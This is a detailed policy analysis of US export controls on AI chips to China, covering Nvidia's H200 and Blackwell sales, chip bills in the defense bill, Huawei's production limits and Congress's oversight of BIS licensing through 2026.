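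The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took the opposite view of China's alternatives in a letter to Lutnick about the H200. The letter described chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities" and said that restrictions had driven China to increasingly desperate illegal purchases. Smuggling supports the committee's view, because buyers seldom take legal risks for a product they can replace locally. The evidence is not conclusive, since some buyers may want Nvidia's chips mainly to keep using software written for CUDA.

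The limits are also less unilateral than they appear, because American rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These rules prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. A buyer in Brazil can order from Huawei, but Huawei needs a factory that can make the chips. The argument therefore depends on whether other suppliers have enough comparable chips to sell.

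This claim is hard to reconcile with the case for bargaining. If China has all the chips it needs, as Huang said in May, it has little reason to give up anything important for American ones. A president could still trade chips during a short period when Chinese chips are improving but not yet good enough, but that would be a case for selling quickly, and it would weaken every year.

### Keeping chips out of the defense bill

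Some opponents object to including chip measures in the annual defense bill. In November 2026, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill without them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues that this would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

The procedural case for separating the measures is reasonable. Negotiators settle the final text in private, and most members then have to vote on the whole bill. A senator who supports military pay but thinks the Blackwell ban is too rigid cannot vote for one and against the other. Technical thresholds may also get less scrutiny than they would in a separate debate.

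Supporters of using the defense bill can answer that Congress has already examined several of the measures. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act as a separate bill, and the Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Opponents also have to explain why the defense bill was a suitable way to pass ECRA, the law that gives the president the discretion they want to protect.

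### How Huang and the administration moved

Huang has long said that he accepts some export controls. In December 2025 he pressed senators to remove a provision that would have made sales to China harder, according to The National (2025). Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* reports that he said he wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first," but criticized the GAIN AI Act, which would have required that.

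Republican senators disagreed about how much weight to give Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's views. Mike Rounds said Nvidia recognized that export controls were important for national security. John Kennedy skipped the meeting with Huang and said he did not consider him an objective, credible source, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the sales, but that does not make the arguments for them wrong.

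In June 2026 Huang told shareholders that Nvidia would put national security ahead of a commercial opportunity if the two conflicted, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Nvidia then announced the halt in H200 shipments to China during the 11 days in the fall between Huang's resignation and reinstatement. ABC News reports that he returned at Trump's behest.

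When Huang gave a statement to two House committees on December 1 of that year, lawmakers were investigating chip smuggling and his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. He accepted that national security must set some boundaries on chip sales. "Within those boundaries," he wrote, "I believe America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win."

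Huang still opposed a complete ban. By then Congress was mostly debating Blackwell chips, and he went further than Trump's policy by telling the House committees that selling them to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican leaders want tighter controls and chose which passages to highlight. In an earlier summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), they also reported that he deferred to the government on military uses of his technology and said he did not know that China's military used Nvidia chips, which makes his testimony more useful on markets than on military risk.

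Two days later, in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang supported these principles:

- The world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.
- America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.
- Open models are important for innovation and for research on AI safety and security.
- The government sets policy, and Nvidia has to comply fully.

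He also called for industry and government to work together against smuggling. In his written testimony, he endorsed none of the chip bills and did not ask for permission to sell to China. His second principle matches the stated aim of the GAIN AI Act, but he did not say that Congress should put that principle into law. The principle is also compatible with selling Blackwells to China, as long as American customers come first and get more. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, was less open to such sales. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut," according to Hendrix's transcript.

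The Trump administration has supported both restricting and easing chip exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. That same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Oren Cass, the chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, repeated the plan's words at a House hearing in January 2026, then said he had copied them verbatim from the administration.

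The administration has defended its discretion over export controls more consistently than it has defended selling chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead, and in November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its rules on overseas data centers. Officials also gave technical help on bills that Sacks or the chip industry opposed.

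Other technology executives oppose selling to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He too has a commercial interest, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.

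### Undoing country caps and promoting exports

The campaign for easier exports had its clearest success against the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule let companies sell freely to 18 close allies and capped exports to most other countries outside China and its partners. Each capped country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a B200 has 36,000:

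H200s under the cap = 790 million ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900

B200s under the cap = 790 million ÷ 36,000 = about 21,900

ByteDance planned to rent 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Those chips alone would have exceeded the country's cap, but companies with special approval could have built data centers outside the caps.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the rule would hand important markets to competitors. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to drop the numerical limits for countries such as Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel. Seven Republican senators asked Lutnick in an April letter to withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would withdraw it, two days before companies had to start complying, so Congress never had to vote.

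Trump then ordered the government to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack." The July 2025 order is meant to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries, according to Mintz. It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, software, models and security measures for foreign buyers. Selected packages could get help from federal lenders but would still have to comply with export controls.

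Slow licensing could undermine that effort. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications were stuck at BIS, including some for sales to friendly countries. In November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

Those who want tighter controls worry that chips sold to partners will end up serving China. According to Mintz, people inside the administration had the same concern about the deal with the United Arab Emirates. Easier exports to partners are safe only if buyers keep the chips and control who can access them remotely, so a working location check could make more sales possible.

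None of the main chip bills would loosen controls on China itself. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would tighten them, and the others would add conditions or enforcement powers. Opponents of tighter limits have little need for their own bill, because a president who wants to allow more sales to China can change the rules without Congress. They only have to stop the restrictive bills to preserve that option.

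### The exemption for trusted American companies

The AI OVERWATCH Act would itself make some exports easier. Like the GAIN AI Act, S. 4456 would let trusted American companies send chips to their own data centers in partner countries without two kinds of license. The exemption covers Blackwell chips as well as weaker ones, because the bill defines restricted chips as a subset of covered chips.

The U.S. Senate text would waive the requirements in two sections of the export regulations. Section 742.6 contains the main license requirement for advanced chips, which since 2023 has applied to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Section 744.23 covers items for certain supercomputers and chip factories. Other requirements in the regulations would remain, including those for weapons programs and for companies on BIS's list of restricted buyers.

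The exported chips may not go to China, Hong Kong, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and the trusted company or its subsidiary must keep ownership and control of them. BIS would have 90 days after enactment to seek public comment and write standards for choosing the companies. The standards would resemble those in the GAIN AI Act, with security measures, annual audits or statements of compliance, a 10% limit on investors from countries of concern, and no more than half of the company's computing power abroad. They would also have to include strong "know your customer" checks, controls on remote access, and a preference for chips and components from factories that support American chip manufacturing.

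Suppose a company owns chips with the computing power of 1 million B200s and wants to expand in the Gulf. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar approval for trusted American companies, but with tighter limits:

| | AI Diffusion Rule | S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could place outside the United States | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Most it could place outside the United States and close allies | 250,000 | 500,000 |
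| Most it could place in one country outside that group | 70,000 | 500,000 |

BIS could add limits for each country when it wrote the standards, but S. 4456 does not require them. Half of a very large company's computing power could therefore end up in one Gulf state. That would give the host government leverage over the company, because the government controls the power supply and could seize the buildings.

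The ownership condition does more to prevent smuggling. A cloud company that keeps its chips isn't reselling them, and BIS can inspect its records and penalize it at home. But the company can still rent those chips to a customer in Shanghai. The required security measures target illicit access, so whether they would stop a legal rental depends on the standards BIS writes and on its separate rules for remote access.

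Foreign buyers would gain less than American companies. If BIS designated Microsoft, it could expand its own data centers in Abu Dhabi without a license under these rules, while G42 would still need one to buy the same chips. The bill would require officials to consider extending the program to certain allied countries, but not to extend it. A partner that wants to own its computing power may find the program less attractive than American companies do.

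Negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 4, 2026, so it was still unclear whether the exemption would survive. The version they were discussing was already milder than S. 4456 in other ways. If they kept the ban on Blackwell sales to China but dropped the exemption, cloud companies would lose the part of the bill that benefits them most.

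## Whether chip sales strengthen or slow China's AI industry

Supporters and critics of selling AI chips to China disagree largely because they predict different effects. White House AI adviser David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China more reason to develop its own. As Khawam describes this theory, sales preserve American leverage and take customers from Huawei and Cambricon, two leading Chinese AI chip designers. Critics predict that sales will give Chinese developers computing power China cannot make itself, and that Beijing will build up its own chip industry anyway.

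Selling American chips to China could both strengthen and slow its AI industry, because a Chinese company could use them to train a better model and also buy fewer chips from Huawei. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips China can make and how many American chips Beijing lets in.

### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei does not publish its output, so outsiders estimate it. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Estimates may differ partly because each 910C contains two processor dies, which some analysts may count separately.

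CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders, averages two forecasts for 2026 and converts them into H200-equivalents by comparing total processing performance (TPP). The average implies one Huawei 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H200. CNAS assumes the newer 910D roughly matches Nvidia's H100, which has the same TPP as an H200.

| Forecast for 2026 | Chips | H200-equivalents |
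|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 300,000 910Cs | about 227,000 |
| Bloomberg | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 910Ds | about 553,000 |
| Average used by CNAS | | about 390,000 |

The two forecasts are far apart, and their average may leave out some Chinese production because Bloomberg's forecast covers only Huawei and not Cambricon. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, assumed that Huawei would use all the memory China could get, so CNAS treats the firm's forecast as China's total.

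Memory explains why the SemiAnalysis forecast is so low. The United States restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), the SemiAnalysis report, projected that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. A 910C uses eight:

910Cs that the memory allows = 2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000

Processors were less of a problem. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026. Suppose Huawei got 5% of that capacity for AI chips and each wafer yielded 30 working dies:

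Processor dies per year = 60,000 × 12 × 0.05 × 30 = 1,080,000

910Cs that the dies allow = 1,080,000 ÷ 2 = 540,000

Even this small share of SMIC's capacity would supply twice as many processors as CXMT's memory could support. SMIC is also constrained because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so it uses older machines that need more steps. Huawei took 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, which describes 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same production lines. Huawei also needs that capacity for phone processors. Smaller designers may therefore run short of wafers even while Huawei runs short of memory.

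Huawei's earlier output also depended on a source of chips it may not be able to use again. CNAS says Huawei probably used another firm, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the view that memory is still the main limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in November, although Huawei was shipping its own without saying who made it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

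Huawei's expected sales suggest that the lowest production forecast, 300,000 chips, was too low. The company expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That would average $40,000 per chip if Huawei sold 300,000, a high price for chips weaker than an H200, and about $17,000 if it sold Bloomberg's figure of 700,000. The comparison is rough because the revenue may include complete servers and the product mix has changed since the forecasts.

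Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, including chips made with stockpiled and smuggled memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, but Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

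These estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures for Huawei's sales volumes, and CNAS uses the SemiAnalysis forecast directly. If SemiAnalysis misjudged the memory supply, the error could affect several published comparisons.

Converting chips by TPP may also overstate what Chinese chips can do. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Tom's Hardware ranks Huawei's newer 950PR between the H100 and the H200, but behind the H200 in computing power and memory bandwidth. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system delivers about 300 quadrillion operations per second but draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. China can build such systems if it has enough electricity, but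 each uses 384 scarce chips.

### How the January 2026 rule could allow nearly 900,000 chips

To estimate the January 2026 rule's 50% cap, CNAS had to work out how many chips of each model US customers had received, because chipmakers do not publish deliveries by model and country:

1. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. CNAS attributed 2 million of them to the H200, because it was not in commercial use until the second quarter of 2024.
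2. Epoch AI estimated that AMD had sold enough MI325Xs to match 97,000 H200s.
3. The United States had 74.4% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025, and countries other than China had 11.5%. CNAS took the US share of sales outside China to be about 85%.

Half of the US total is the cap:

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 = about 891,000 H200-equivalents

The H200 accounts for 850,000 of these, so the result depends mostly on CNAS's estimate of H200 sales and on the American share. The share is a weak point because CNAS based it on where all large AI computers are located, then applied it to sales of two chips. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

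| Assumptions | Cap in H200-equivalents |
|---|---|
| CNAS's assumptions | about 891,000 |
| Nvidia sold 1.5 million H200s | about 679,000 |
| US customers received 70% of the chips | about 734,000 |
| Both changes | about 559,000 |
| BIS also licenses H100s and other eligible AMD chips (CNAS's estimate) | about 2.3 million |

IAPS reached nearly the same results. Its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* puts the cap at up to 900,000 H200-equivalents before counting future US sales. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* starts from US sales of just under 2 million chips and concludes that exports on this scale would seriously improve China's most advanced AI. CNAS expects the cap to rise only slightly because American buyers have moved on to newer chips.

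By CNAS's figures, the cap is 2.3 times the computing power Chinese factories would make in 2026. Even with the lowest cap and the higher production forecast, China could import slightly more than it would make that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the cap is cumulative and the production figures cover one year.

The cap of 890,000 H200s also looks smaller relative to American supply in late 2026 than it did in January. CNAS calculated then that this many chips would nearly match all the computing power OpenAI had deployed. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in processors it makes with Google. H100s and H200s have the same TPP, so that is more than twice the cap. Selling China the full amount would greatly increase its supply of chips but would still leave it with less computing power than the United States.

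### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

Both predictions assume that Chinese companies will buy American chips if Washington allows it, but Beijing has repeatedly stopped them. After Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, large orders never arrived, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. That October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

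China responded similarly to Trump's H200 decision in December 2025. Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam. In January, according to CNAS, customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter China, while other officials told companies to buy them only when necessary and discussed exemptions for research and universities. Beijing later gave some large companies conditional approval but reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips as well.

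Nvidia could not easily plan its production for China. On March 5, 2026, Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had halted production for that market. Twelve days later, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had orders from many customers and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Zafar's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* reported that Nvidia was still not sure it would earn any revenue from these sales.

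Beijing began to relax its restrictions over the summer. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000, and wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne and based on unnamed sources.

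Nvidia's accounts cast doubt on the larger figure of 600,000 chips. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that would be 96,000 chips, close to the 100,000 that the ten approved companies would have if each received 10,000. A stock of 600,000 would be worth $15 billion at the same price, and earlier sales are unlikely to explain the difference because US exports had been minimal before mid-July. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, or the sources overestimated it.

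The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia then stopped these shipments without explanation and left them out of its sales forecast. The unsold stock in Hong Kong is a plausible reason. The US government still allowed H200 sales in early December, so resuming shipments would depend on Nvidia and the Chinese government.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price. On the unofficial market in mainland China, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much if Chinese chips were an adequate replacement.

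Chinese companies want more American chips than their government lets them have, and analysts disagree about why Beijing restricts purchases. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls its refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," because the chips would ease a severe shortage. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University thinks China would rather create demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Negotiating for better chips would explain a short delay more easily than nearly a year of restrictions. Beijing can ease the shortage and still create demand for Chinese chips by reserving Nvidia's H200s for training and using domestic chips for inference.

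### What Chinese developers say and what they build

Chinese developers often complain of a shortage of computing power. At a conference in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist called it the main constraint and said there was no more than a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Another Chinese scientist, whom Matt Pottinger quoted to Congress, said the gap with the United States might be widening.

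These statements deserve some weight because a company gains little by telling customers and investors that it will probably lose. But developers also have reason to emphasize a shortage when they want permission to import chips. They were also discussing their chance of taking the lead, and a company can stay close behind the leader even if it is unlikely to overtake it.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones, about six months behind by Huang's estimate in December 2025. If computing power alone determined quality, China would be much further behind, because it has so few chips of its own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, many of which they published. It also found that some developers had begun to train models on Chinese chips and that more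 were using them for inference.

A good Chinese model may not show that Chinese chips are good enough, because its developer may have trained it on American ones. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer, thinks this training may have taken place in data centers outside China. Other developers may have used smuggled chips. Outsiders cannot measure how much of the models' quality comes from good engineering and how much comes from access to American hardware.

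Companies also need chips for more than training. A company might train a strong model on several thousand rented chips and still lack the hundreds of thousands needed to serve users or run many experiments at once. Such a shortage would not show up in published test scores, but the orders for millions of weaker graphics cards suggest that it exists.

### When an American chip replaces a Chinese one

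Chip imports can weaken Huawei if it has trouble finding customers, but not if it has trouble making enough chips. Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to 1.5 million H200s in a year, and Chinese factories can supply the equivalent of 390,000. If China imports 890,000 H200s, the total is 1.28 million, which is still less than companies want, so Huawei can sell everything it makes. The imports add to China's computing power without replacing any Chinese chips.

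If Chinese factories could make the equivalent of 1 million H200s, the same imports would bring the total supply to 1.89 million. Chinese manufacturers might be left with 390,000 unsold chips and would have less money for their next products. Sales would help weaken Huawei, as Sacks expects, but they would still give Chinese developers the computing power of 500,000 more H200s.

Huawei's supply problems suggest that the first case is closer to conditions in 2026. The second case could become realistic around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects. Sacks's prediction may therefore become more accurate, but China would also have less reason to buy American chips if it had enough good ones of its own.

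Imports could still weaken Huawei's position while its chips are scarce. Extra supply would lower the prices Huawei can charge, and developers with H200s would have less reason to adapt their software to Ascend chips. Beijing's rules limit the second effect, since a company that must run its finished models on Chinese chips has to adapt its software anyway.

The growth of China's chip industry does not help much in choosing between the two predictions. The market research firm TrendForce projected in December 2025 that Chinese suppliers would win about half of a fast-growing domestic market in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June the two companies were on course to dominate the market for AI servers. Sacks can attribute this growth to years of American restrictions, and his critics to Chinese subsidies and purchasing rules.

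Nvidia's former 95% share of the market is better evidence for Sacks, because it shows Chinese companies preferred American chips when they could buy them freely. Beijing's import restrictions also support part of his argument. Chinese officials would have little reason to keep out chips their companies badly need unless they thought those chips would hurt domestic suppliers.

But those restrictions also suggest that US approval of chip sales is not enough to keep China dependent on American chips. China created its national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the AI chip controls, and set aside more subsidies the same month Trump approved H200 sales. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." He represents companies that want government support, but Beijing has acted in line with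 his description.

On balance, the evidence favors the critics' view that chip sales will strengthen China's AI industry over the next few years. China cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so most imports would add to its computing power, and its government has shown no sign of slowing its own chip program in response. The critics' forecast of how much China would gain has been less accurate, since Beijing let in only a small part of the chips that the January rule allowed.

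### The data that would settle the question

The AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) would require the administration to produce a strategy document, which is a useful guide to the missing evidence. To estimate how many AI chips China can make, officials would need to know SMIC's wafer output, the share of working chips on each wafer, and the number of memory stacks from CXMT and Huawei's unnamed supplier. If memory production rose quickly, American sales would soon start to displace Chinese chips instead of adding to them.

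Officials would need to know how many American chips Chinese developers already use, including rented and smuggled ones, to judge what those developers could achieve with Chinese chips alone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information, such as from "know your customer" checks. A leading model verifiably trained only on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that China could manage without American ones. If Chinese developers fell further behind after the November 2026 rule restricted overseas rentals, that would suggest they had relied heavily on American chips.

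The hardest question is whether American sales would slow China's own chip program, because nobody can observe what Beijing would have done under a different American policy. Officials could partly test this by comparing companies that received about 10,000 H200s with similar companies that received none. If those with H200s bought fewer Ascend chips over the next year and stopped adapting their software to them, that would support Sacks's prediction. If they bought just as many Chinese chips and trained better models, that would support the critics' prediction. Beijing decides which companies may import H200s, so officials would also need to know whether it had required those companies to buy Chinese chips.

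## How Congress supervises export licensing with its existing powers

Congress can investigate chip exports without a new law. Committees can demand license records, question Commerce officials in public, subpoena reluctant witnesses, delay nominees and set the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Lawmakers used most of these powers in the dispute over Nvidia's H200 and learned a good deal, though often months late. But committees cannot use any of these powers to stop a license that BIS has decided to grant.

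### Who may see a license application

An export license application contains details a company would not want its competitors to see, such as its customers and the quantities it plans to ship. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) therefore requires officials to keep license records from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires BIS to give license information to any committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction when its chair or senior minority member asks. The minority member's right is unusual because the minority party normally has little power to compel an agency to hand over documents. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked this right on July 23, 2026 to seek information about the enforcement of AI chip controls.

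Other members can write letters, but this provision does not oblige BIS to answer them. It also sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for ignoring a request. If BIS does not respond, the next step is usually a subpoena, which the minority cannot issue alone.

Members who receive confidential records may not publish them unless the full committee determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has similar access but may disclose confidential submissions only to Congress.

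These rights are less useful when BIS stops requiring a license for a sale, because a committee then has no application to request. In a letter of July 29, 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren complained that BIS had changed the United Arab Emirates' status so that the state-backed company G42 could buy advanced AI chips without a license.

### The license records made public in November 2026

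On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS records on chip licenses for China covering December 2025 through May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the figures for four buyers.

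| Buyer | Nvidia and AMD chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Other Chinese buyers | about 608,000 |
| Total | 879,868 |

BIS approved only about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips that companies had asked to sell to China, but that amount is close to the 50% cap in the January 2026 rule, which Egan and Sanders had estimated at about 891,000 H200-equivalents. BIS may therefore have approved nearly everything its own rule allowed. The match could be partly a coincidence, since the estimate depends on uncertain sales figures and an AMD MI325X counts for more than an H200.

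The records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped," according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report on the documents. The BIS summary is dated May 11 and covers 21 applications, according to the same report. It adds that Nvidia had applied in December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Nvidia responded that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

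Mast emphasized that all four buyers in the table appear on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so his criticism applies less to them. But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The list does not itself prohibit exports to a company, so BIS could legally approve the sales.

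Exporters could argue that the release was unlawful if the full committee did not make the decision that the statute requires. The committee's announcement credits Mast's own authority and mentions no such decision. Mast could reply that companies did not submit BIS's summary of its decisions in confidence, though that defense would be weaker for the applications themselves. The provision sets no penalty for members who disclose records, so the practical risk for Mast is small. The greater risk may be that BIS responds more slowly to the next request.

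### What Commerce told lawmakers about the H20 and H200

Members of Congress objected to the chip decisions soon after the administration made them. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 18, 2025, days after the government agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. The administration kept its policy and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

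The H200 decision drew more protest but followed a similar course. At a House Foreign Affairs hearing in January 2026, witnesses and lawmakers called on the administration to reverse it, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). BIS still put its rule into effect that month.

On February 10, Lutnick said that Nvidia "must live with" the license terms, which he said officials had worked out with the State Department, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). When a senator asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on using the chips, he deferred to President Trump and did not explain how BIS would discover a violation.

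In later hearings, officials gave accurate but incomplete answers about quantities. On February 24, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked how many H200s BIS had approved. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told her committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Standard reported that Lutnick likewise told a Senate hearing, "We have not sold them chips as of yet," and said the Chinese government was holding up purchases to protect its own industry.

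Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, questioned Lutnick about H200 exports on April 22. In a May 5 letter, he asked for three missing figures within a week: how many H200s the department had licensed for China, how many more it planned to license, and how many had shipped by the end of April (Senator Coons's office, 2026). BIS had a summary of its approvals by May 11, but the public did not see it until Mast released it six months later.

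Kessler told House members on July 14 that few H200s had shipped but did not give a number, according to a policy brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), which opposes the sales. By then BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips. A member who heard only that few had shipped could have concluded that BIS was licensing cautiously, but the Chinese government was responsible for much of the delay.

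In a March 23 letter, sent days after the Super Micro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged Lutnick to pause and review all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) quotes their complaint that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. The senators also asked Lutnick to investigate whether Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials who granted licenses, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

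Although Banks and Warren come from different parties and sit on the committee that oversees BIS, they could only ask it to pause approvals. BIS appears to have continued granting them. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of the telecom equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive approval.

### The 2025 law requiring reports to Congress

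Congress had already tried to make one kind of disclosure automatic with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (H.R. 1316), which President Trump signed on August 19, 2025. It requires the commerce secretary to send an annual report to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The first was due by August 19, 2026.

For each application it covers, the report must give the applicant, the item, the user, the user's location, an estimated value, the application date and the decision. It must also list the date, place and result of any end-use check, an inspection to see whether a buyer is using goods as promised. The public may see only the aggregate statistics, and the secretary must leave out anything that could jeopardize an investigation.

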